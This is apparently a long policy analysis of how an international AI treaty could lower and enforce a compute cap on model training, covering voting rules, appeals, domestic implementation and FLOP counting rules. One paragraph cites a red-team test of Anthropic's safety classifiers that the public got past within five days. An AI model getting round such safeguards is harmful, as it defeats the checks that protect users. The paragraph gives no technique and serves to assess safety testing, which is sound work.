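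The UN Security Council can act faster than any of these bodies, and it can bind states that never joined the AI treaty. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council must first find a threat to peace. It can then order measures that all UN members must carry out, if nine of its 15 members vote in favour and none of the five permanent members votes against. It has used this power to impose general laws. Resolution 1373, adopted 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism. Resolution 1540, on keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups, was adopted about seven months after it was first publicly proposed in 2003. The Council could order states to apply either a fixed limit of 10²⁵ FLOP or whatever limit the central body currently sets. The second option would make later cuts binding without a new resolution,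 but the permanent members would give up their veto over those cuts.

The last column below shows how much compute would have been needed, on the day of the proposal, to train the most capable models that a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow by the time it took effect. It assumes that algorithms improve threefold every year.

| Model | Votes needed | Can a state stay out? | Time from proposal | Effective cap (FLOP) |
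|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARPOL | Two-thirds, then no blocking objection | Yes | At least 22 months | 7.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 1971 drug convention | Two-thirds of the Commission | Partly | 12–18 months | 3–5 × 10²⁵ |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Two-thirds, with a majority in both groups | No | 12–14 months | 3–3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No objection, or two-thirds of the Conference | No | 12–20 months | 3–6 × 10²⁵ |
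| 1961 drug convention | Majority of Commission members voting | No | 6–12 months | 1.7–3 × 10²⁵ |
| Security Council | Nine of 15, no veto | No | Weeks to months | 1–2 × 10²⁵ |

A central body could compensate for the delay by proposing a lower threshold than it needed at the time. But it would have to justify that threshold with a forecast of algorithmic progress instead of a measurement, which would make the proposal easier to dispute.

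### The clauses in the draft AI treaties

Under MIRI's draft, published by Scher and colleagues, a threshold change would take effect much faster than under the older treaties, at least at first. The Director-General of the technical body may change a FLOP threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The Director-General may also change the size of cluster that needs monitoring, currently 16 H100-equivalents, which would have to fall along with the limit on training. To last longer than 30 days, a change needs approval from the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

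An emergency cut that lapsed after 30 days would give the technical body much less power than it first appears to have. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about a month on 10,000 H100s, so the cut would delay such a run by roughly the time it takes to complete. The draft doesn't specify whether the Director-General could issue the same order again on day 31. A Director-General who tried it would risk being recalled by the Council, which also makes the appointment.

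MIRI's other version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It keeps the 30-day power but gives the final decision to a council of 15, with the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states. If members cannot agree within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to lower the limit for every party. Neither Washington nor Beijing would have a veto, and this is the clause that both governments would be most likely to strike out. The drafters say that they are "not well-versed in international law".

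The *Appendixes* to Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* propose that the agency agree on limits through discussion with the signatories, but do not specify a required majority, an objection period or a date of effect. One sentence suggests that the agency could lower the limit alone. That would be quicker than either of MIRI's versions, but governments would have to trust the agency more.

### Whether a majority should be able to bind a minority

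The case for majority decisions begins with the fact that a fixed compute limit weakens by a factor of ten in about two years. Ratification by the states that matter can take longer, as it did for the Kigali amendment, so a treaty that relies on it will always be enforcing an outdated limit. Tacit acceptance is quicker but lets states opt out, which does more damage here than in shipping. A rule on ships' waste still reduces other countries' waste when one country rejects it, but if a country with enough chips rejects a cap on training, developers can build the forbidden model there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If cuts have to be quick and no state may opt out, they must be decided either unanimously, which lets any member block a cut, or by some form of majority.

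The first two steps are sound if algorithms keep improving at roughly this rate. The third needs a qualification. An opt-out by a country with no large data centres would do little harm as long as the other parties controlled where chips went. The treaty must bind the few states that could host a run above the new limit, and a majority vote is least likely to work on the strongest of them. If the council outvoted the United States, its decision would be legally binding, but it would have no obvious means of enforcing it. Majority voting would be more useful for stopping a middle-sized power from holding up a cut that the United States and China both wanted.

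Governments will also object that they never consented to the new number. The usual reply is that they consented to the procedure for changing it, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did. But those parties knew roughly how far the procedure could go, since nobody can cut the use of a chemical below zero. A compute limit has no such natural end. Scher and colleagues warn that if algorithms keep improving at the historical rate, ordinary consumer computers will eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a government that accepts majority decisions on a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP also accepts that a majority might one day restrict computers in people's homes.

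Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, makes a more practical version of this objection. He assumes an agreement between NATO members and China in which no party can remotely switch off another's chips. The great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. He expects governments to change their minds about the risks and benefits of AI faster than in other fields, so they are more likely to break a treaty that leaves them no lawful way out.

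The United States and China might also refuse to join a treaty that lets a majority lower the threshold. Scher and colleagues expect the permanent members of the Security Council to sign only if the agreement serves their national security and economic interests. If majority rule kept either country out, it would leave the largest possible gap in the cap, which the rule was supposed to prevent. A veto would do less harm, because although it may leave the limit too high for a year or two, both countries stay inside the treaty and their data centres stay open to inspection.

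Whether an outvoted state is bound also depends on how quickly it can leave. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, because signatories would need time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. A cut on the Montreal model takes at least six months to enter into force after the vote. Under Finke's rule, a state that lost the vote could give notice the next day and leave before the new limit applied. The draft accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* prevents this by requiring 12 months' notice. A departing state would also have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and could still face military action if it then worked towards superintelligence. These terms would hold a state to a majority decision, but governments would see them before deciding whether to sign.

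A better compromise would be for the treaty to lower the limit threefold on a fixed date every year unless the council voted to stop it, so that the limit would still fall if states failed to agree. The Montreal Protocol works partly like this, since Article 2A lists the cuts and their dates years ahead and the parties need to meet only to change them. The United States and China could keep their vetoes, but a veto would then block a suspension of the schedule instead of a cut. Governments would know the minimum pace of reduction when they signed, and the drafters could add a floor to protect ordinary computers. The weakness is that the drafters would have to guess the rate in advance. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, threefold cuts would leave the limit about 11 times too loose after two years, and the central body would still need an emergency power to catch up.

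### Who could challenge a threshold decision

A state that opposed a cut to the threshold could argue that the central body had broken the voting rules, exceeded its powers or misread the evidence. Arguments about powers are likely wherever a treaty has a fast procedure for technical changes and a slow one for everything else. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by vote, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment under Article 2(10). By analogy, a cut from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP would be an adjustment that parties could make by vote, while replacing FLOP with pretraining loss would probably need an amendment. The draft accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a similar distinction. A council majority may change definitions and methods, but a fundamental change to the purpose of an article needs the acceptance of every party. A government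 could plausibly claim that a thousandfold cut, which brought university laboratories under a rule written for the largest companies, was such a change.

The drug conventions offer the clearest example of how an appeal could work. Any party can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review a decision of the Commission, within 90 days under the 1961 convention and 180 under the 1971 one. The Council can confirm, alter or reverse the decision, which stays in effect during the review. An AI treaty should copy this rule. If an appeal suspended the lower threshold, a developer could finish a large training run before the ruling, and the model would still exist if the appeal failed.

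Neither of MIRI's drafts provides an independent appeal. In the book's version, a party can raise a concern about how the treaty is working, and if the concern is about another party's conduct, that party must reply within five days. The dispute then goes to the Executive Council. This may work for an accusation that someone is hiding chips, but in a dispute over a threshold the Council would be judging its own decision. ControlAI's proposed tribunal would suit these cases better, if governments gave it the power to hear them.

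Challenging a decision on the evidence would require data that the parties could trust. The book's draft lets the agency test models trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether to revise the thresholds. If a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP proved dangerous, that would be strong evidence for going below 10²⁵. A test that found no dangerous ability would be harder to use in an appeal, because it may have missed one.

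Developers would have no direct part in any of these procedures. They would have to persuade a government to bring a challenge, or sue over the national measure that applied the lower threshold to them. Such a suit can succeed even when the measure implements a binding international decision. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled a regulation that had frozen the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN Security Council sanctions list, because the EU had given him no fair chance to contest it. The Security Council's own decision remained binding on states, and a government in that position has an international obligation that conflicts with a ruling of its own courts.

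### How the limit could go up again

Governments can in effect relax a compute limit without a vote by leaving it unchanged while algorithms improve. Under the two-member version of MIRI's draft, raising the numerical limit requires the same consensus as a lasting cut.

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, besides a cautious joint project. They want several years of success in alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, along with expert agreement on which methods work and strong controls on misuse and proliferation. They leave the details open, and older treaties offer little guidance. Finke examined the exit clauses of eight regimes, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for declaring the regime's purpose achieved. Most of the clauses deal with a state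 that wants to leave early.

Finke then compares possible triggers for raising a compute limit. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe, and developers can use the wait to prepare for a rush. A period without serious AI incidents is also easy to verify, but anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident, and safety below the limit is poor evidence of safety above it. Finke rates progress in safety research and social preparation as the most accurate sign, though it is the hardest of the three to verify.

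Choosing a safety test as the condition for raising a compute limit is hard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a test in which people spent a combined 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and none of them got it to produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When Anthropic opened a challenge to the public, several people beat it within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have raised the limit even though the safeguards could be broken.

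Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. This is a reasonable way to get governments that disagree about the dangers to sign a treaty. However, a state that wants the limit gone could refuse every proposed condition and every extension until the agreement ends. A safer rule would keep the existing limit in force until the parties agreed to replace it, although fewer governments might accept it.

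The size of the first increase would matter as much as the conditions for it. If the central body started with a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and cut it to a third each year to keep the permitted capability constant, the cap would be about 4 × 10²² FLOP after five years. If the parties then restored the original cap, developers could immediately train models as capable as those that would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start, which is more than any of the proposed treaties would have allowed. Finke envisages a series of gradual increases. After a long restriction, each increase would have to be small, and the resulting models would have to be tested before the next one.

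## How the new threshold becomes a duty of the national regulator

A threshold decision binds the states that joined the treaty, but regulators and companies act under domestic law. Suppose the central body lowers the limit on training from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP while an American statute still prohibits only runs above 10²⁶. A company that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would put the United States in breach of the treaty without breaking any American law. If the national regulator ordered the company to stop, the company could challenge the order in court and would probably win. Other governments could protest to Washington, but they would have no claim against the company.

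### Routes into domestic law

An international rule has direct effect when national courts and officials apply it as it stands. Under the Dutch constitution, decisions of international institutions can also have direct effect. A decision whose content can bind individuals binds everyone in the Netherlands once the government publishes it, and it overrides conflicting Dutch statutes. Direct effect therefore depends largely on the treaty's wording. A Dutch court could directly apply "no person may train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP", but probably not "each party shall take measures to limit training", because the second wording leaves the choice of measures to the state.

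American and British regulators would almost certainly need implementing legislation, a national law that turns a state's treaty obligations into rules for people and companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that American courts could not enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice because neither the treaties nor any act of Congress had made the judgment domestic law, even though the United States had an international obligation to obey it. China's constitution does not specify the domestic status of treaties, so a Chinese regulator would probably need a national law or order too.

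Implementing legislation can copy the treaty's limit or refer to it. A statute that copies 10²⁶ FLOP stays at 10²⁶ until the legislature amends it. A statute with a dynamic reference instead prohibits training above the treaty limit "as changed from time to time", so each cut takes effect in domestic law without a new statute. Since 2015, British ministers have been able to write shipping regulations that follow an international rule as it changes, instead of reissuing them after every amendment at the International Maritime Organization.

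If a legislature has to copy the new threshold into national law, the delay could cancel the entire reduction. A decision on the Montreal model takes 12 to 14 months to bind states. If the legislature then needed another year, threefold annual progress in algorithms would bring the effective cap back to between 9 × 10²⁵ and 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the old limit.

### How much a state promises

A treaty can require a state to achieve a result or only to exercise due diligence, which means making a serious and competent effort. The Montreal Protocol requires results, so a country that consumes more of a chemical than its limit allows is in breach, however hard its officials tried. In a 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea described a duty of due diligence. A state that sponsors a mining company must adopt suitable laws and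 enforce them, but it is not responsible for every violation the company commits.

MIRI's draft requires states to prevent forbidden training. This sounds like a duty to succeed, but international courts may read it more leniently. In 2007 the International Court of Justice interpreted the duty to prevent genocide as a duty to use all means reasonably available. If the draft is meant to require success, it should say so explicitly.

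The treaty could reasonably require results where the government has control: a law in force by the deadline, and no run above the limit in a declared facility or in the state's own projects. But even a diligent government might miss a hidden cluster, and if the treaty made it liable anyway, officials who found one would have a reason to keep quiet. A duty of due diligence avoids that problem, but a reluctant government could claim to have met it by pointing to a strict law and an inspectorate with no staff. The treaty would therefore have to specify a minimum effort, such as a number of inspections.

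### An ozone decision without domestic force

The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) shows what can happen when a statute refers to a treaty but not to the decisions that fill in its details. It concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, industrial countries had to stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties would approve at later meetings. In March 2004 the parties approved 8,942 tonnes for the United States. Up to 7,659 tonnes could be new production and consumption, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The parties had also agreed that countries should permit new production only where stocks fell short.

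The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full 7,659 tonnes, although American stocks appeared from the record to be at least as large as the entire approved amount. An environmental group sued and lost. The judges held that the parties' decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act, the statute that implements the protocol, and that other countries could enforce them only by negotiation. They gave the example of a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, and said nobody would think American law had changed if diplomats later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour.

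A threshold decision could fail in the same way, but the ruling leaves open the possibility that better drafting could prevent this. The Clean Air Act defines the protocol to include "adjustments", the changes that parties can adopt by vote to tighten existing limits. Both sides in the case accepted that the decisions on critical uses were not adjustments, so the court did not have to decide whether an adjustment would bind the EPA. Another section of the act requires the agency to speed up its own phase-out when the parties tighten theirs. After the Copenhagen adjustments of 1992, the EPA issued a matching rule in December 1993.

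Congress took the opposite approach with methyl bromide. It required the EPA to follow the protocol's timetable as it stood on 21 October 1998, and to be no stricter. An AI statute with a fixed date like that would prevent a regulator from enforcing later cuts to the threshold.

Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a blog post by a lawyer who had advised the US delegation at the 2003 and 2004 meetings, suggests that the decisions may have bound the United States internationally even if its courts could not apply them. The lawyer had never heard anyone claim that the decisions had no legal force at all. But the D.C. Circuit took the other parties' failure to use the protocol's non-compliance procedure as a sign that they saw the decisions as political commitments. The drafters of an AI treaty could prevent this argument by stating in the treaty that a threshold decision changes its annex and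 is legally binding. The national statute should then use the treaty's term for such a decision.

The case also shows how hard it might be for citizens to make a regulator act. American courts hear such suits only from people who can show a likely injury. In this case, the EPA had estimated the added lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer at 1 in 129,000, and the industry had estimated it at 1 in 200,000. The judges inferred that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would develop cancer because of the rule. No one could produce a comparable figure for a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a court might dismiss a suit against an AI regulator that failed to act without deciding whether the regulator had broken the law.

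### A treaty duty in American drug law

Some laws require a national official to carry out an international decision. Under section 811(d)(1) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, if a treaty in effect in October 1970 requires the United States to control a drug, the Attorney General "shall issue an order controlling such drug", and can do so without the usual hearings and findings. The clause covers the 1961 drug convention, so a vote by a UN commission can oblige the Attorney General to act. A court can order an official to perform a mandatory duty like this one, but it will seldom overrule a reasonable decision when the law lets the official choose whether to act.

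The clause does leave the Attorney General one choice. American law has five schedules of drugs with different levels of control, and he picks the one he considers most appropriate for meeting the treaty obligation. Officials have used this discretion both to keep controls and to loosen them. In 1972, according to a Justice Department opinion, the federal drug agency relied mainly on the treaty clause when it proposed to refuse a petition on marijuana without any medical review. The Drug Enforcement Administration's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) used the same clause in April to move approved medicines containing marijuana, and marijuana under state medical licences, from the strictest schedule to the third. The agency reasoned that the third schedule, together with import and export permits, satisfies the treaty.

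The order took effect on the day of publication. SAM and NDASA (2026), two groups that oppose it, argued in a court petition that it exceeds the Attorney General's authority. An appeals court declined in September to suspend the order (Angell, 2026, *Federal Court Rejects Marijuana Opponents' Request To Block Trump's Rescheduling Move*), and the challenge was still pending in late November. Whoever wins, an AI statute should use its fast procedure only for lowering the limit. Otherwise a government could raise a limit that was stricter than the treaty required and cite the treaty to justify skipping the hearings.

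A regulator would have less room to interpret a limit in FLOP than a choice among five schedules. A FLOP limit would also avoid a source of delay. In 1977 the D.C. Circuit ruled that if more than one schedule would satisfy the treaty, the drug agency must still ask the health department for a scientific evaluation. A treaty limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would leave a regulator with nothing comparable to evaluate.

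Congress designed a different procedure for the 1971 convention on psychotropic drugs, and it is a better model for AI. Before the UN commission votes, the health department publishes the proposal, invites comments and makes a recommendation that binds the American delegate. If the decision requires stricter American controls and the health department agrees with it, the ordinary domestic procedure begins. If that procedure would miss the treaty's deadline, the U.S. Code requires the Attorney General to issue a temporary order with at least the minimum controls. An AI statute could likewise give companies and scientists a hearing before the central body votes, when their evidence can still change the threshold, because a later hearing can only delay it.

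### European duties with and without a date

The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official text of part of the EU's AI Act, shows how much discretion a legislature can leave over when a duty applies. The Commission "shall" amend the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example after algorithmic improvements. It would do so by a delegated act, a rule the Commission makes under powers the legislature has given it. The European Parliament or the member states' Council can block it within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

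Bertuzzi reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). It would be hard to prove in court that an update had become "necessary". An international cut to the threshold would not settle the matter either, because the legal article on amending the EU threshold doesn't mention such a cut as a reason to amend. The Commission also could not use a delegated act to turn a threshold for extra duties into a ban on training, since the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for Parliament and the Council.

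A deadline makes a duty much easier to enforce. EU law on pesticides and disinfectants required the Commission to adopt criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and in December 2015 an EU court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. But the criteria did not appear until 2017. A developer could finish dozens of month-long training runs during a delay that long, so the new limit should take effect on the deadline even if the regulator has not acted.

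In EU banking supervision, a central institution can give orders to national regulators. Since 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area, while national authorities supervise most of the rest. The ECB can give these authorities general instructions on how to supervise those banks, and can require them to use powers that they have under national law but the ECB lacks under EU law. They have to comply because EU regulations have direct effect, and EU courts can settle disputes about what the ECB may order. A central body for AI would have no such legal system behind it. Each country's legislature would have to require its regulator by statute to follow the central body's instructions, and could later repeal that requirement.

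### Clauses for a national AI law

| Clause | What the statute would provide | Where the need appears |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic update | The domestic limit falls to any lower limit in a threshold decision | Methyl bromide decisions without domestic force |
| Deadline | The lower limit applies on the treaty's date, with or without a new rule | Late EU criteria for chemicals |
| No exemptions | Only the central body can permit a run above the limit | The EPA's generous reading of "critical uses" |
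| Reporting | The regulator sends its data to the central body, including trade secrets | A secret national stockpile |
| Funding | Fees on large data centres pay for inspections | Thin staffing in Brussels |
| State projects | The limit binds the military, intelligence agencies and public laboratories | The AI Act's military exception |

The deadline matters most for the 30-day emergency cuts in MIRI's draft. A regulator that needed a month to publish a rule would never enforce such a cut before it expired. The government should still publish the new number on the day it arrives, because a court would be reluctant to punish a company for exceeding a limit it could not have known about.

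A national power to grant exemptions can undermine a strict limit. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state no general right to refuse an inspection, but the American law that implements it lets the President refuse one that may threaten national security. An AI regulator with a similar power would face pressure to exempt companies its government considered national champions. The treaty could still allow exceptions for narrow uses such as medical research, provided the central body approved each one.

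Confidentiality claims might prevent an AI regulator from telling the central body how many chips a company owned, unless the statute explicitly allowed it. The EPA kept the size of the national methyl bromide stockpile secret because companies were suing to keep the data confidential and the agency's own regulation barred disclosure until the courts had ruled. Reports would also have to be frequent. Parties to the Montreal Protocol send in their annual figures up to nine months after the year ends, by which time a developer could have finished several forbidden runs.

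Each cut to the threshold brings more and smaller projects under the rules, which adds to the regulator's workload. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission gained the power in August to demand access to advanced models. By October, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement, even as it backed a proposal for an international body to monitor AI safety. The ECB avoids depending on yearly budgets by charging the banks it supervises. An AI regulator could similarly charge data centres fees that rise with the number of chips.

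The AI Act does not cover systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The same exception in a law that caps training would let a government train models it forbids everyone else to train. Civilian inspectors might never get into a military data centre, so the statute would need to provide another means of inspection, such as inspectors with security clearances who report to the same central body. In the United States, Congress could also prohibit federal spending on any training run above the limit. Officials who paid for such a run would then violate budget law, even if the regulator could not enter the site.

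### Whether Congress could accept an automatic limit

The automatic-update clause is the most likely to fail in an American court. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which may let a federal agency make rules if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Private groups may help as long as the agency keeps the final decision. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set binding rules for the whole industry. Four years later it upheld a revised version that let a government commission change the producers' proposals. The Court has never decided how these principles apply to an international body.

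Pennington and Zorn (2023), in *The Controlled Substances Act*, argue that the treaty clause in American drug law is unconstitutional because it lets the WHO and a UN commission determine what American criminal law prohibits. Both are lawyers who work on cannabis cases, so they have a professional interest in the result. Their strongest support comes from the D.C. Circuit, which warned in the methyl bromide case that treating the parties' decisions as law would raise serious constitutional questions. But Congress passed the clause more than 50 years ago, and the Supreme Court has not struck it down.

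In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a telephone subsidy fund for which a private company calculates the figures behind the charges, although Pennington and Zorn had expected the Court to become stricter about delegation. The majority reasoned that a federal agency remains in control. That reasoning would not protect a statute under which an international council's threshold took effect without any American decision.

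Congress could remove the doubt by letting the American regulator reject each cut, but the central body's decision would then be little more than a recommendation. Congress would do better to write the lower limits itself. The statute could list 10²⁶ FLOP, 3 × 10²⁵, 10²⁵ and so on down to a floor, with each limit taking effect when the central body announces it. The Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement in 1939, when it upheld tobacco regulations that applied in a market only if two-thirds of the growers approved. It reasoned that Congress had exercised the legislative power itself and had only set a condition for the regulations to apply. A list would also suit a treaty that cuts the threshold threefold each year, because Congress would know every limit when it voted.

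A president could still treat a compute limit as a matter of discretion. In 2003 Congress passed a law on the diamond trade that would take effect only after the President certified that the World Trade Organization or the UN Security Council had approved it. President George W. Bush considered this an unconstitutional delegation and treated the certification as discretionary. His objection was not a court ruling, though, and a list gives the central body much less power than an open reference to whatever number it chooses. For emergencies that the list does not cover, Congress could let the American regulator impose a temporary lower limit on its own judgement.

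### How independent a regulator has to be

Chinese regulators have found it difficult to keep the kind of independence that ControlAI wants. China created a separate electricity regulator in 2003 and merged it into the national energy administration ten years later. In November 2020 the authorities halted the stock market listing of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder publicly criticised them. Few observers thought the regulators had acted without political direction. China also tends to enforce its AI rules in campaigns that follow the leadership's priorities.

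Local leaders could also obstruct enforcement by delaying an inspection or filtering what the national regulator learns. They advance partly by delivering growth and investment, and some have a large AI company or computing centre to protect, such as iFlytek in Anhui or the cloud data centres in Guizhou. Beijing can overcome such obstruction by sending its own inspectors, as it did during its clean-air campaign. An international body could help by supplying equipment and training to local officials, which would also let its staff see how those officials work.

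Relying on competence and outside verification instead of independence therefore makes sense as long as the national leadership wants to comply. If the leadership decides to exceed the limit, a competent regulator that obeys orders will help to hide the training run. An independent regulator would be an obstacle, but probably not for long, since a government willing to break an AI treaty could also replace the regulator. To guard against this, outsiders need evidence they can collect without the regulator's help.

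In the United States, too, an AI regulator might keep its independence only as long as the President tolerated it. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the President. In May 2025 the Court let President Trump remove members of two federal boards while their lawsuits continued, although the law allowed their removal only for cause. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also promotes Europe's AI industry.

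European banking law has a narrower and more useful idea of independence. It forbids the ECB and national supervisors to take instructions from governments, but national supervisors must still follow the ECB's instructions. An AI regulator could likewise apply the limit without a minister's permission but have no power to raise it. Automatic updates to the limit would support this, because a regulator with no say over the number can concede less to a minister or a company. Ministers and companies would then turn to influencing how the regulator counts FLOP and which sites it inspects. The central body can check both only if the regulator has to hand over its raw data as well as its conclusions.

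## What counts as training in breach of the new limit

A regulator with no say over the limit still has to decide which training exceeds it. To establish a breach, it must show who did the training, that the computation exceeded the limit under the legal counting rule, and that the limit already applied at the time of the training. For some penalties, it must also show intent.

The date a new limit takes effect matters most for a run already under way. Suppose a company is using 20,000 H100-equivalents to train a model up to the current limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. The cluster delivers about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so the run needs about 145 days. On day 60, when the company has used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the central body cuts the limit to 10²⁵. With 90 days' notice, the new limit applies from day 150, and the company finishes lawfully five days before then. If the cut takes effect immediately, the company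 is in breach if it continues training, because the run passed 10²⁵ FLOP on day 15.

### Whose act it is, and whether intent matters

The national law has to specify who must obey the limit. California's SB 53 applies to whoever "trained or initiated the training" of a model above its threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A company that hires a contractor to do the training is therefore still responsible. A law that caps training should also bind the operator of the data centre, who can switch the chips off. If the company and the chips are in different countries, both governments should have to act.

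Other parts of today's laws would leave gaps if a training ban copied them. New York's amended law covers "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A revenue test spares small companies some paperwork, but under a cap it would exempt a start-up with rich investors and no sales. The duties in the EU's AI Act fall on companies that place a model on the European market, whereas a ban on training has to apply before there is a model to sell.

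A breach should begin when a developer starts a run that it plans to take past the limit. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should already estimate total training compute before pretraining starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the AI Act's threshold. If only crossing the limit were an offence, inspectors who learned on day 1 that a developer planned a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could not stop it until it crossed the limit, perhaps on day 15.

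The regulator should not have to prove intent before stopping a run, since a model trained over the limit by mistake is no safer than one trained over it deliberately. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues presumes that anyone who develops AI above the limits without authorisation aims to create superintelligence. That presumption may be enough to justify an order to stop, but a criminal court would probably want evidence of what the defendant knew.

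### Which computation counts

The Commission's guidelines contain the most detailed counting rules now in use, although they do not bind the courts. They generally require developers to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Scher and colleagues count any process that optimises a model's parameters. In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre counts every computation that could have affected the finished model, including the computation behind any other AI model whose output went into it. He stops tracing back where a human has significantly changed the material.

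| Computation | European Commission | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, except training a separate scoring model | Counts, with a lower limit for post-training | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, including discarded data, unless the data are public | No explicit rule | Counts |
| Training the teacher in distillation | Does not count | No explicit rule | Counts |
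| Experiments | Failed experiments do not count | Large searches count if they update parameters | Trials that a person discards do not count |

Whether a training run is lawful can depend on whether the limit counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by an AI model. Training a model of 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If another model of the same size generated 150 trillion tokens and the developer kept one in ten for training, generating them would take another 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. The Commission's rule includes the discarded text, so the total is about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over a limit of 10²⁵. The project would be lawful if only the computation spent on adjusting parameters counted.

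The Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. Under a ban, a developer could use 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to generate text, publish it and then leave that compute out of the total. A treaty should make developers count the compute used to generate any data they produced or paid for, whether or not they published it.

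Reinforcement learning needs a clearer rule than either text provides. A model may generate many attempts for each adjustment to its parameters, and generating them can take more computation than the adjustment itself. The Commission's examples do not include these attempts, although its general rule should cover them because they contribute to capability. The guidelines exempt the computation used to train a reward model, which scores the attempts. A strict limit should count all of this computation, or developers will shift computation to whatever is exempt.

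The sharpest disagreement is over distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose a company trained a teacher with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP before the limit was lowered, and afterwards uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to produce a student. Under the Commission's rule, the company counts the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs but not the compute used to train the teacher, so the student could stay below 10²⁵. Under Aguirre's rule, the student's total is at least 9.8 × 10²⁵.

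Aguirre's rule reflects the danger better, since the student may gain abilities that a developer could not have produced from scratch with 10²⁵ FLOP. But it is hard to apply to text from the open web, because older models wrote some of it. Cooley reports that New York's legislators originally included models distilled from a frontier model in their definition, then removed that part. A workable compromise would count the teacher's compute only when a developer deliberately collects its outputs for training.

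Developers can also train with lower-precision numbers, which lets a chip perform more operations per second. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Scher and colleagues use the total number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not lower its count by switching to 8-bit numbers.

The Commission accepts estimates within an error margin of 30%. A developer that honestly reported 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore have used 1.17 × 10²⁵. This does little harm when the threshold triggers only reports and evaluations. But a ban should require the top of the error range to stay below the limit, so a developer with a 30% margin could plan for no more than about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ansari points out that EU, US and British rules have all relied on developers' own figures, so even a perfect counting rule would need independent checks.

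### A run already under way

Stopping the company's run on day 60 would not punish it retroactively. International human rights law and the US Constitution forbid governments from punishing people for acts that were lawful at the time, and the first 60 days of training remain lawful. The company commits an offence only if it continues the run. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the US Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a man in Georgia who had bought alcohol legally before the state banned possession. The state could seize the alcohol because the ban applied to keeping it after the law took effect.

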